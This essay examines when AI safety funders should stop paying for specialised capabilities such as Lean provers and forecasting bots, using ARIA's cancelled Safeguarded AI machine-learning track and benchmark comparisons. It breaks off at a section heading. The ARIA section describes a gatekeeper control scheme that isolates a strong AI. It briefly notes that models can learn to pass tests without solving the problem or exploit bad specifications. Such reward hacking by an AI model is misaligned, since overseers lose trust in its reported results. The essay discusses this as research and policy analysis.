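# When safety funders should stop building capabilities that frontier models will soon supply

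## The decision a safety funder faces

Government agencies, foundations and private donors pay for work to make advanced AI less dangerous. Some of that money goes to teams that build AI capabilities, such as models that write mathematical proofs or forecast events, because safety researchers and public officials need them. Companies that develop general-purpose models may soon sell the same capabilities to anyone. A funder then has to decide whether to keep paying for a separate version.

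Suppose a university team asks a foundation for three years of funding to train a model that writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a mathematical argument. The team wants the model for formal verification, which uses such proofs to show that a system meets a written specification. For example, engineers could prove that the software controlling a power grid never enters a certain dangerous state. The model would meet a real need, because few specialists can write these proofs by hand and the work takes them a long time.

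General-purpose models are meanwhile getting better at the same task. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them in a simple loop in which the model edits a Lean file, reads the checker's errors and tries again until the proof passes or the budget runs out. One of the tests, FATE-X, has 100 algebra problems at or beyond the level of a doctoral qualifying exam. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 81 of them at $113 per problem, and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 at $38. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model whose weights anyone can download, solved 43, while Leanstral 1.5, a specialised prover, has a published score of 34. The university team would finish in three years and would have to beat the models on sale then.

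### Who pays, and for what

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder in the field, according to the 2026 digest *AI safety funder bulletin*, and is funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn finances, has typically given $30–40 million across about 100 grants in recent years. The digest also lists the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, so at least one safety funder partly owns a company whose models might make its grants redundant. Smaller donors often pool their money in funds such as the Long-Term Future Fund, which made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, or roughly $42,000 each, before EA Funds announced a successor in 2026. EA Funds expects far more money to arrive, citing an estimate that AI wealth could add $37–100 billion a year to intended philanthropic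 spending. If even a small part of that reaches AI safety, funders will see many more proposals like the one above.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has made the largest government bet of this kind described here. ARIA (2025) committed £59 million to a programme to combine scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs, so that "gatekeeper" AI systems could check the actions of other AI systems. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA set aside £18 million within the programme for one non-profit to develop the machine-learning parts, but cancelled this track in November 2025 because it expected many of those capabilities to arrive anyway.

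Forecasting is another capability that funders have paid for. In its *Request for Proposals*, Coefficient Giving planned to spend $8–10 million on AI forecasters and on reasoning tools such as fact-checkers, with typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million lasting six months to two years. Its staff already thought that frontier models might match the best human forecasters before 2030 without special training. For the reasoning tools, they therefore looked for work that AI companies "may not provide by default". Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund at the end of March 2026 and moved key forecasting grants to other funds. The fund's page gave no reason, so the closure is poor evidence about whether AI companies will provide these capabilities by default.

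A third group of grants pays for automating research. In its *Request for Proposals*, the Foresight Institute invites teams to build open-source AI research assistants, such as agents that read papers, generate hypotheses, and design or run experiments. The institute gives about $5 million a year across the four categories of its AI safety programme.

### What arrives without the funder

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. GPT-5.6 Sol was a frontier model when Moalla and colleagues tested it, but it will be old by the time the university team delivers. The team would probably fine-tune an existing model rather than train its own from scratch. Fine-tuning means training a model further on narrower data or tasks, in this case a large collection of Lean proofs.

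The team would also write a scaffold, the software around a model (prompts, tools, memory, control flow) that lets it carry out longer tasks. Scaffolds can matter a lot. On the twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, an undergraduate mathematics contest, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 solved seven in a scaffold built by Moalla and colleagues, three more than it had solved in Numina's scaffold without Numina's helper model. Replacing Opus 4.5 with GPT-5.2 in the Moalla scaffold added five more solutions, bringing the total to all twelve.

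Default supply is when ordinary commercial AI development produces a capability without the safety funder's money, as with the Lean skills of Gemini and GPT. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) expect markets to produce most valuable applications soon after they become feasible, though they add that markets have gaps and need time. They think a funder might speed up the most obviously profitable applications by only weeks or months, but could speed up applications that are harder to imagine or sell by many months or even years.

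The default date is when the people who need a capability can get it through default supply. This can be well after a company announces the capability. A water utility that is not allowed to send its control software to an outside server has to wait for a good enough model that it can afford to run on its own machines. For that utility, the results of DeepSeek V4 Flash are more informative than those of a stronger model available only through a company's interface.

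The head start is the time between a funded project's delivery and the default date, and it is zero if the project delivers later:

head start = max(0, default date − delivery date)

If the university team delivers in January 2030 and utilities could buy an equivalent in July 2030, the head start is six months. If utilities could buy one in 2028, there is no head start, however good the team's model is. Each month of delay in the project shortens any head start by a month.

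The zero in the formula matters when the default date is uncertain. Suppose January 2029 and January 2031 are equally likely. There is then an even chance of a one-year head start or none, so the expected head start is six months. Using only the average default date, January 2030, would give a head start of zero. A funder should therefore work with the range of possible dates, because a single best guess can make the expected head start look too short or too long.

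Some parts of a project are complements, meaning they gain value as models improve. A correct specification is one example. Moalla and colleagues also ran their system on 236 targets marked as open in Formal Conjectures, a collection of research conjectures written in Lean. It settled eight. It also exposed several statements that did not express the intended conjecture by proving them false, including a version of the Poincaré conjecture with a missing hypothesis. A strong prover will prove or refute a statement as written, even if the statement is wrong, so correct specifications matter more as provers improve. Benchmarks can be complements too. ProofBench, which Epoch AI tracks, has 100 private problems with vetted Lean statements, and its makers can run each new model on them.

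The university proposal may well contain both kinds of work. The fine-tuned model competes with the next frontier model, while a library of checked specifications for power-grid software would make that frontier model more useful to grid engineers.

### Which technologies come first

In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual rationale for paying for a head start, which he called differential technological development. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He thought people probably could not prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential from being developed, but could affect how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what order.

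Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies the idea to AI itself in *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*. The note recommends encouraging AI for forecasting, policy analysis and negotiation, and limiting AI that can do AI research. Governments could fund the helpful kinds through grants or prizes, build them directly, or promise to buy access to a system that meets a set standard.

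Spillover works against this aim. It happens when work meant for safety unintentionally speeds up general or dangerous AI capabilities. Coefficient Giving, for example, considered whether its forecasting grants might produce useful training data for AI developers or encourage them to chase benchmark scores. It judged the net effect more likely to be good, partly because the sums were modest.

The risk varies a lot between capabilities. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, consider automated negotiation tools peripheral to AI progress, with very little effect on its overall speed. They worry more about automating research, because progress in one field may help to automate another. This concern applies to grants such as the Foresight Institute's, because an agent that users can adapt to any science can presumably be adapted to machine learning,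 and Forethought considers AI research the most worrying capability.

### Three ways to become redundant

A company may build the same thing. If chip designers and banks would pay for a proof-writing tool, some firm will probably make one, and the funder's money then mostly replaces private investment. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt note that the market may take a year or two to adjust, so funding could still provide some head start. Paying customers are the evidence to look for. If there are none, or they want something else, the funder has a stronger case for paying for the work. Coefficient Giving gives the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its users. Mild flattery can make customers happier, so companies have a reason to leave some of it in. Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* applies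 similar reasoning to interactions between AI agents that belong to different people or firms. The foundation expects market forces to address some of the problems while others "fall through the gaps".

A general model may also do the task without anyone having built a product for it. Earlier generations of translation software became obsolete in roughly this way when deep learning arrived. A lack of customers does little to prevent this. Models trained hard on mathematics and programming in general could become good at verifying power-grid software even if no AI company cares about that task. A funder who finds no commercial competitor in the niche has checked for the first kind of redundancy but may still face this one.

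Later AI may instead make a tool very cheap to build. For example, a tool that turns one utility's old engineering manuals into draft specifications might take programmers a year to build today and a coding model a few days in 2029. Somebody would still have to want the tool, commission it and check the output, so it might never arrive by default. The funder should probably postpone the grant and keep a smaller sum for later, since a flat refusal could leave the utility with nothing. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend taking seriously the option to "just wait and have it done cheaply later", because it frees people for other work.

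They do not think this rules out funding capabilities. A funder can choose applications with weak commercial incentives, or work that will take longer to automate because it needs human input or slow biological experiments. Even a short head start may be valuable if it comes at a critical moment.

### A narrower question than whether to fund safety

A foundation can turn down the proof-writing model and still consider AI safety research a good use of money, because much of that research produces something other than a more capable model. *The Alignment Project*, a fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), offers up to £1 million per project for research on keeping advanced AI systems safe and under control. AISI reports £27 million of total funding and more than 800 applications in the first round. Making a model more capable does not show whether it behaves as its developers intend,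 and probably makes that question more urgent.

The line is not perfectly sharp, because safety researchers also write code, run experiments and search the literature, and later models will do more of this for them. It makes sense for funders to ask which parts of any research grant are labour of this kind. The answer affects the budget and timing of the work, but it does not determine whether the research question is worth asking.

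### The order of the decision

The funder should first define the capability it is buying precisely enough to test. "Formal reasoning" is too vague, but "Lean proofs about industrial control code that the checker accepts, at under $50 each" can be tried on today's models before the funder signs anything. The test has to be fair to the models. Goedel-Architect's developers, who built a specialised system, reported that a simple baseline using DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 54.5% of a 200-problem sample of Putnam problems, with 32 attempts at each. Moalla and colleagues got 89% on the full set of 672 with the same model, in a single long attempt per problem. A funder who had seen only the weaker baseline would have overestimated the need for a specialised system.

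If current models fail a fair test, the funder next estimates when future models, or a product built on them, will pass it for the intended users. This gives a default date, or preferably a range of dates. The funder then considers how long a head start the project can expect, what the users would do with it, and whether starting later would give nearly the same result for less money. A head start of four months is worth little to a utility that needs a year to approve new software.

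It only makes sense after that to ask whether having the capability early would help or harm safety. A longer head start is not necessarily better, because it does more harm where spillover outweighs the protective use. If the grant still looks worthwhile, the funder has to compare it with what else the same money could buy, which for the university team might be the library of specifications without the model.

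The funder needs to decide how to stop before making the first payment, even though that question comes last in the sequence. By the second year, the team will have hired people and promised results. Its members will know best whether a new frontier model has overtaken them, but their jobs will depend on the answer. The grant agreement can specify the test, who outside the team will run it on new models and how often, and which parts of the work will continue if a model passes.

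## How ARIA cancelled its machine-learning track

ARIA looks for programmes whose results are "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention", which is in effect a test of whether others would supply them anyway. The machine-learning track seemed to pass that test when ARIA launched its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024, but by November 2025 the programme's director no longer thought it did.

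### The plan of 2024

David Dalrymple, a software engineer and the programme's first director, started from a complaint about existing safety tests. A developer can put a long list of questions to a model, or ask skilled users to provoke dangerous answers. If these methods find nothing, a user with a different prompt or scaffold may still find a problem. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that covers every plausible starting condition in the place where the system will work:

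for every condition C in I: P(unsafe outcome | C) ≤ p

Here, I is the set of conditions that a mathematical model of the environment allows, and p is the highest acceptable risk. In ARIA's programme thesis, Dalrymple gives the example of a controller that must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming somebody who would have been safe if the controller had done nothing.

The "gatekeeper" is the workflow that would produce such guarantees. For a power grid, engineers and AI assistants would first write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what counts as safe. A much stronger AI, isolated at a secure site, would then design a controller and look for a proof that it meets the specification. The operator would install the controller only if a small checking program verified the proof. Because checking a proof is far easier than finding one, people wouldn't have to trust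 the strong AI, but they would still have to trust the model of the grid, since the proof covers only what that model includes.

ARIA split the work into three technical areas. The first, originally called Scaffolding and now Tooling, would produce a language for the models and specifications, a database, a proof checker and an interface for human experts. The second was machine learning. In the third, teams would apply the workflow to problems such as balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains or planning clinical trials.

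Dalrymple also hoped that a successful demonstration would change what governments thought possible. They might then agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with such guarantees. In a simplified game-theoretic model, he found that this agreement could be stable if the effort took less than 15 years and meanwhile delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI.

### What the £18 million was for

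In its call for proposals of April 2025, ARIA set four objectives for the machine-learning track:

- help experts turn scientific knowledge into formal models of the world, including what is uncertain;
- draw correct conclusions from those models efficiently, for example with neural networks that approximate calculations too large to do exactly;
- check whether a proposed action or plan meets the safety specification, for example by searching for a proof, and reject it if the estimated risk is too high;
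- train controllers that perform well within the safety limits, with a backup controller that takes over when the check fails.

The team would have worked mainly by fine-tuning existing frontier models. Each new frontier model would have competed with the team's work, but would also have given it a new model to fine-tune. The team's value would therefore have depended on how much its fine-tuning still added to the best model available at the time.

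ARIA also wanted the £18 million to go to a new kind of organisation, a single UK non-profit whose board had the sole mission of ensuring that decisions about developing and releasing the technology served humanity at large. Companies and universities could not host the work directly, but they could set up a separate non-profit to do it. Staff would work in a secure environment to prevent leaks of model weights and most ideas for algorithms. ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* added that the organisation should protect most inventions as trade secrets, while sharing information with foreign counterparts where this helped joint safety.

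ARIA planned to publish the tools but keep the machine learning secret, because a method that makes AI systems reliably meet any specification would also work for a malicious one. The application allowed up to 10 pages for technical questions and up to 40 for organisational questions about governance, security, funding and staff.

### From the first call to the cancellation

In August 2024, ARIA's *Request for EOI TA2* (2024) planned the track's first funding call for later that year, but ARIA did not open it until 2 April 2025. This first phase offered a total of £1 million to up to five teams, each of which would have the equivalent of one or two full-time staff and spend three and a half months writing a full proposal. ARIA funded "a handful" of teams.

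The second phase was open to everyone. ARIA published the call for applications for the £18 million on 25 June 2025 and set a deadline of 1 October. Applicants had to show that, if they won, other funders would contribute at least £3.6 million. ARIA planned to choose the winner in November or December, and the work would run from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027.

ARIA had seen that general AI progress might overtake the track, and it had also warned in April that it might fund nobody. Applicants had to propose a measure for each of the four objectives and record how well off-the-shelf tools already did on it. They also had to predict how scores on these measures would change over two years, given both their own work and general progress. If the applicants separated the two effects in their forecasts, ARIA had several estimates of how much the track would add. It has not cited any such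 estimate in its explanations of the cancellation.

Dalrymple described the decision in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview published on 28 November 2025. He said that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he had expected at that point. He was reacting to a run of four or five models, and he saw the same pattern in measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities.

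Dalrymple had come to think that ARIA would probably select no team. A dedicated team now seemed much less valuable, because he expected many of the capabilities to arrive soon by default. But he had not realised that ARIA could abandon the selection so close to the deadline. He mentioned his doubts to Nora Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, and to ARIA's chief technology officer, who asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" He quickly agreed. They then called the chief executive, who agreed too.

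This evidence supports only part of the argument. METR mostly measures software work, so its results give good reason to expect that general models will soon write training code or clean up engineering data, but weaker reason to expect them to prove properties of a neural network that runs a power grid. In the May 2026 thesis, ARIA also cites Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and has a similar limitation. Dalrymple does not mention running the latest models on tasks from the four objectives, which would have tested the argument directly.

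His forecast that ARIA would select nobody is also hard to interpret. He explains it by saying that frontier models would soon supply the capabilities anyway, but one of the open questions he listed in 2024 was whether the track would attract strong enough participants in the UK. Outsiders cannot tell how good the applications were, or whether an outstanding one would have changed his mind.

### Where the money and the programme went

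ARIA moved the £18 million into tooling, to widen its scope and deliver it faster. This was a large change, since Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice for applicants from early 2025, had put the budget for the software platform and its interfaces at £14.2 million. By May 2026 the tooling area was fully funded, though the thesis does not break down the added money.

The original tools were mainly for proving things about physical systems and their controllers. ARIA now also wants to cover software, computer chips and groups of interacting AI agents. It is also redesigning the infrastructure, because today's proof software is designed for people. In the new design, many AI agents would work on a large proof at once, each with its own copy of the database. The database could reject any entry that lacks a valid proof, and it would keep failed attempts for others to see. AI would find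 the proofs, and a small trusted program would check them.

ARIA changed the applications area next. It had set aside an initial £5.4 million for teams to study what users needed, collect data and design benchmarks. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains. ARIA let these projects finish but dropped the planned second call, which would have paid for applications in physical systems.

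The reason differed slightly from the one for the machine-learning track. ARIA had wanted to show that developers could offer powerful AI through a gatekeeper with much less risk than through a general-purpose chat interface. The demonstration made most sense if the riskiest models stayed unavailable to the public. ARIA concluded that frontier progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". If anyone can use such models without the gatekeeper, a demonstration on one power grid does less to reduce the danger.

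ARIA chose cybersecurity as the new focus. Dalrymple expected AI to bring large changes to society sooner than he had thought, and software offers faster feedback than power stations or hospitals. AI also lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks. His leading idea in November 2025 was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, was a precedent. Its formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, was about to become ARIA's chief executive. The approach was hard to scale because the effort of writing proofs grew quickly with the size of the system. ARIA hopes that AI can now do most of the proof writing.

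Ammann later replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple stayed on as technical adviser. Her May 2026 thesis adds a second reason for changing the programme, which is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA therefore turned to making society more resilient, for example through secure software that is useful even if no government signs an agreement.

The programme now has two areas, Tooling and Applications. Tooling covers theory, infrastructure, ways for people to direct and audit the work of AI agents, and the social questions of who sets the specifications and who can trust a proof. Applications is now labelled "Technical Area 2", which in older documents means the cancelled machine-learning track.

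How much AI agents can help depends on how reliable and well aligned they are, and Ammann is unsure whether ARIA should assume that frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030. She also asks how fast the methods can spread beyond cybersecurity, whether this would justify another applications call in 2027, and who will maintain the tools after the programme ends that year.

The new plan has produced little evidence so far. The first cybersecurity call closed on 1 July 2026, and ARIA then promised to announce the winners "in the coming months". It also accepts new proposals on a rolling basis. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* lists the call at £20 million, with about £2.5–3.5 million for each of three to six "Blue Teams". These teams will work in eight-week cycles to build software components with machine-checked proofs of their main security properties, and a separate partner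 will try to break what they build.

### A toolkit that AI companies can train on

ARIA had always planned to publish its tools. After the cancellation, Dalrymple also wanted AI companies to train their models on them. In an ordinary coding exercise, a model earns a reward when its program passes tests, and it may learn to pass them without solving the problem. With the toolkit, the exercise could require both a program and a proof that it meets its specification for every input. ARIA's small trusted checker would accept or reject the proof, which would make cheating much harder. A model could still exploit a badly written specification, so somebody would have to review the exercises carefully.

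If companies train their next models on the exercises, those models will be better at proving things with ARIA's tools, which will make the tools more useful. The frontier progress that made ARIA's machine-learning track look redundant would then be a reason to build the toolkit. This depends on companies wanting the exercises. Dalrymple says they are eager for new, challenging tasks, but he names no company that has agreed to use these.

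The plan also fits poorly with ARIA's earlier caution. In April 2025 the agency wanted the machine learning kept under tight security because of the "substantial misuse risks". Seven months later its director invited frontier companies to develop much of the same capability and sell it. Training on proofs could also spill over into better programming or general reasoning. The added risk may be small, since AI companies already train models on formal mathematics. Dalrymple calls the arrangement a "win-win" and does not discuss this risk in the interview.

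### Was it the right decision?

The programme's schedule supports the decision, although Dalrymple does not mention it. The theory teams were to give the software developers the full specification of the modelling language in September 2026. The machine-learning team would have received the finished tools in August or September 2027, only a few months before its funding ended in December. Some components might have been ready earlier, but a complete gatekeeper could hardly have been finished before the last months of 2027. The track would have had a head start only if frontier models still could not do the work by then.

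Frontier models were most likely to supply the proof search, because a computer can check the results, which lets companies train on them at scale. Drafting formal models from papers, spreadsheets and engineering drawings is also close to what general models already do, although no company could train on ARIA's language before it existed. Frontier models were less certain to meet the other two objectives. A controller for a particular grid, or a network that approximates that grid's probabilities, has to be made to order. A good coding model can make it far cheaper to build, but somebody still has to obtain the data, run the training and test the result with the operator.

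Better frontier models would not have provided a secure site or a board that puts the public first. AI companies protect their own weights, but under their own governance. Better models might even have made the sealed site more useful, since ARIA meant it to hold an AI too dangerous to deploy directly. This part of the track was closer to a complement to frontier models, so ARIA could have considered a smaller grant for only the site and the organisation, which would have used whichever model was best.

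There is a reasonable case against such a grant. Containing a capability at one British non-profit achieves little if similar models are available elsewhere, and without machine learning of its own the organisation would have had less to govern. Its international role also depended partly on other countries being interested in gatekeepers. Ammann's doubts about agreement therefore weaken the case for the organisation, whereas Dalrymple's argument that the capabilities will arrive by default mainly concerns the models. Ammann does not make this connection herself and uses her doubts only to explain the turn towards resilience. The new tooling area keeps some of the governance research, such as how affected people can agree on acceptable risks, but nothing in the new structure replaces the secure site.

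The cancelled organisation also had duties to the rest of the programme. Under ARIA's original schedule, it would have approved the requirements for the tools in May 2026 and taken over maintenance of the code in late 2027. Ammann leaves open the question of who will maintain the tools, which arises partly because of the cancellation.

ARIA has explained the decision only in general terms. A useful estimate would have started with a range of dates by which frontier models might meet each objective without extra work, and the probability that they never would. Suppose, for illustration, that the track would have delivered everything at the end of 2027, and that ARIA saw an 80% chance that frontier models would meet the objectives by then anyway and a 20% chance that they would take another year. The expected head start would be 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 months, so the £18 million would have worked out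 at £7.5 million for each month gained. That looks expensive, especially as the applications teams, the first intended users, were themselves due to deliver only at the end of 2027. If the two probabilities were reversed, the cost would fall to about £1.9 million a month.

The estimate would also have needed a value for what ARIA gave up, including the secure organisation and at least £3.6 million of other funders' money. It would have needed to compare this with what an extra £18 million could achieve in tooling, such as how many months sooner the checker would be ready. It should also have covered intermediate options, such as postponing the award by six months or paying only for the organisation. It should have excluded the £1 million budget for the first phase, because ARIA could not recover what it had already spent. Applicants could not recover the time they had put into their proposals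 either, but cancelling could still affect their willingness to apply again.

Even a rough version would have let other funders see how close the decision was. ARIA at least kept costs down by stopping when it did, since it had not yet signed the £18 million grant and had no research team to disband.

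## How specialised systems have fared against later general models

ARIA's director expected general models to overtake a dedicated team before the team could deliver. In recent years, general models have overtaken several specialised systems, taking anywhere from almost no time to about two years. Specialised systems are still ahead in a few areas.

In May 2023 Google published results for Med-PaLM 2, a language model it had fine-tuned on medical questions. It scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. That November, Microsoft researchers got 90.2% from GPT-4 without any medical fine-tuning. They included similar questions with worked answers in each prompt and asked the model to write out its reasoning. They also ran each question several times, reordering the options each time, and took the most common answer.

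By published scores, Google's medical model, Med-PaLM 2, led GPT-4 for six months, until Microsoft published a better way of prompting GPT-4 in November 2023. But OpenAI had been selling GPT-4 since March, two months before Google's paper came out. Only a good prompting method was missing in May, and a hospital with a competent engineer might have found one without waiting for Microsoft.

### Proof-writing models

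Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is the best-known specialised prover. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the company used a fine-tuned version of its Gemini model to translate about a million problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions, into Lean. It then trained the prover by trial and error on some 80 million formal problems. For an especially hard problem, the system could generate variants and train on those alone before trying again.

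AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024. General models could write little usable Lean at the time, so AlphaProof was far ahead of them. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaProof scored 56% on PutnamBench, a set of 672 undergraduate competition problems.

By the autumn of 2026, general models had overtaken AlphaProof. AlphaProof had solved 50 of a set of 100 research conjectures that mathematicians had already settled. Moalla and colleagues ran general models on the same set in a simple loop. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 50 for less than about 30 cents per problem, and 64 for $4.89 per problem. A later proving agent from Google solved 66 with a spending limit of $100 per problem, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved as many with a limit below $9.

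The crossover may have come earlier, because GPT-5.2, which solved all twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam competition in the same loop, had been on sale since December 2025. Anyone who wrote such a loop that winter could have had a prover at least as good as AlphaProof.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 led for a shorter time. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it in April 2025 for anyone to download. Its developers used a general model to break hard theorems into smaller goals, had a small prover attempt these, and trained the final model on the successful proofs. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) reports that it solved 82.4% of miniF2F, a set of mostly school-level competition problems, with 32 attempts at each. It found PutnamBench much harder, with 47 solutions against 28 for GPT-5 run in a short loop, according to a January 2026 table that Requena and colleagues reproduce. Another specialised prover,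 Goedel-Prover-V2, was the first to overtake it, with models 20 times smaller.

Papers published weeks apart in early 2026 could have led a funder to opposite conclusions. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reported in March that general reasoning models did much worse than specialised provers. The paper, which introduced its own specialised prover that solved 28.9% of PutnamBench, said this suggested that skill at formal proof does not readily emerge from general reasoning or coding ability.

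A month earlier, Requena and colleagues had tested general models in a forerunner of Moalla and colleagues' loop. They found that it was competitive with far more complex systems and that Lean's error messages contributed more than any other part. When Moalla and colleagues reran this older loop with Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, it solved 18 of 100 PutnamBench problems. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 47 of 672, or about 7%. The loop probably explains much of the disagreement, because a model that makes 32 separate attempts can't use its earlier failures to correct later attempts.

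*TaoBench* (2026) gives another reason to distrust high scores from specialised provers. It presents problems in two forms, one with definitions from Mathlib, the standard Lean library, and the other with definitions by the mathematician Terence Tao. On the Mathlib versions, general models lost to Goedel-Prover-V2 and even to several provers with only 7 billion parameters. On Tao's versions, they matched or beat Goedel-Prover-V2. The specialised provers had apparently learned both how to prove things and the library itself. Engineers who verify power-grid software would have to write many definitions of their own, so the Mathlib scores would have overstated what these provers could do for them.

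By September the general models had a clear lead on short proofs. *ProofGap* (2026) tested models on 280 single steps from written solutions, with up to eight attempts at each. The weakest general model, GLM-5.2, proved 65% of them, and the best specialised prover 39.6%. The results were closer on the complete exercises, where GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 were still well ahead but GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were no better than the specialised provers. Organisations that can only use downloadable models therefore had less reason to drop the specialised ones. The test also favoured larger models to some extent, since one of the leading provers had only 8 billion parameters.

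### Which proofs came from general models

An AI company's proof is evidence about general models only if a general model wrote it. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes several strong systems that are specialised. Seed-Prover 1.5, which solved 11 of the 12 Putnam problems in 2025, was specially trained to use Lean tools. Aristotle, from the start-up Harmonic, uses a model fine-tuned for proof search and reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

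Numina's system, which solved all twelve Putnam problems, is an intermediate case. It used general models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but its developers wrote a special workflow for the hardest problem, with a budget of $1,000. GPT-5.2 alone later solved that problem for $81.52 in Moalla and colleagues' loop.

The olympiad results give a cleaner comparison between specialised and general systems. Google needed a purpose-built system to win silver in 2024. In 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model that OpenAI had released before the contest, solved all six problems in Lean at about $8 each. Moalla and colleagues also used GPT-5.6 Sol to prove eight open conjectures, including variants of two problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They ran the model in a loop that prescribes no method of proof, so these proofs also count as a general model's work.

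AI companies have also produced much larger results. Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, and OpenAI used about 10,000 agents, which exchanged millions of messages over 88 hours, to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Even if the underlying models were general, few outside users could pay for such an effort, so the dates of these results are not default dates.

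Specialised workflows still occasionally do better. Across 707 benchmark problems, Moalla and colleagues found two that a specialised system had solved and their simple loop, with a comparable model, had not. GPT-5.6 Sol later solved one of these. The other is Erdős problem 125, which Google's AlphaProof Nexus solved by combining Gemini 3.1 Pro with AlphaProof. All sixteen attempts at it with Gemini 3.1 Pro in the simple loop ended when Lean timed out.

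There is less evidence about verified software. Moalla and colleagues expect their lessons to carry over to it, but they tested only mathematical statements, each in a single file, whereas a real control program would have many files that depend on each other. They also could not measure how much of the benchmarks the general models had seen in training, although the 2025 Putnam and the 2026 olympiad were too recent for the models tested on them to have trained on the problems.

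A specialised prover also needs upkeep. Requena and colleagues warn that new versions of Lean and Mathlib appear so often that such a system can soon lose its practical value. A funder would have to keep paying to update it, while the developers of general models have their own reasons to keep up with new versions.

### Forecasting bots

The forecasting website Metaculus has run tournaments since 2024 in which AI bots and ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. It compares the combined forecasts of the best bots with those of the professionals. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

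Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's scores:

| Tournament | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Neither 2026 gap is statistically significant. Individual professionals did somewhat better than one would expect from the team scores. In the summer, four of the ten beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

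Metaculus also enters its own bots, each of which gives a different model the same simple prompt and a news summary. Their results are the best available measure of what the base model contributes. The bot with OpenAI's o1 won the tournament in early 2025, and the one with o3 came second in the following quarter. In spring 2026 none of these bots reached the top ten, and only one, with GPT-5.1, reached the top twenty, so other developers' scaffolds had evidently become more valuable.

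The plain bots' scores against each other suggest the same. In spring 2026 the bot with o3, by then about a year old, averaged 8.46 points, compared with 8.62 for GPT-5.2 and 11.32 for GPT-5.1. These differences are within the margin of error, so Metaculus could detect little improvement from several months of new models with this prompt.

*AI forecasting in 2026* compares a plain bot with members of the public who answered more than three-quarters of the questions in the Metaculus Cup. The bot would have come 37th of 51 in summer 2025, 23rd of 42 that autumn and 33rd of 54 in spring 2026. If better base models alone had nearly closed the gap with professionals, the plain bots should have climbed further.

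The whole gain still can't be attributed to scaffolds. The number of outside bots had roughly doubled since Q2 2025, which by itself would push the plain bots down the ranking, and the plain bots did not always use the newest model. The scaffolds also depend on good models. GreeneiBot2, the spring winner, runs several news and web searches in parallel, some of them with GPT-5, and combines repeated forecasts. Running it with a model from 2024 would help separate the scaffold's effect from the model's. Metaculus concluded from its *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* of 39 developers that scaffolding makes a much larger difference once everyone uses frontier models. That conclusion rests on a correlation between survey answers and scores, so it can't establish how much of the gain came from scaffolds and how much from models.

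ForecastBench, a separate benchmark, shows less of an advantage for specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The leading entries include Cassi, a specialist bot that came sixth in Metaculus's spring tournament, and submissions from xAI and Google DeepMind. None of these differs significantly from the superforecasters. *The copier line* adds that 442 of 527 forecasters on the benchmark scored worse than the market price they had been shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A bot can therefore rank highly by staying close to the market, but that would be of little use to an official whose question no market covers.

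Even if scaffolds give forecasting bots a lasting advantage, a safety funder does not need to pay much for it. A $50,000 prize pool attracted 111 outside bots to the spring tournament. An open-source bot won in Q2 2025, and Metaculus ranked it just ahead of start-ups and other commercial entrants.

### Improving a scaffold or waiting for a better model

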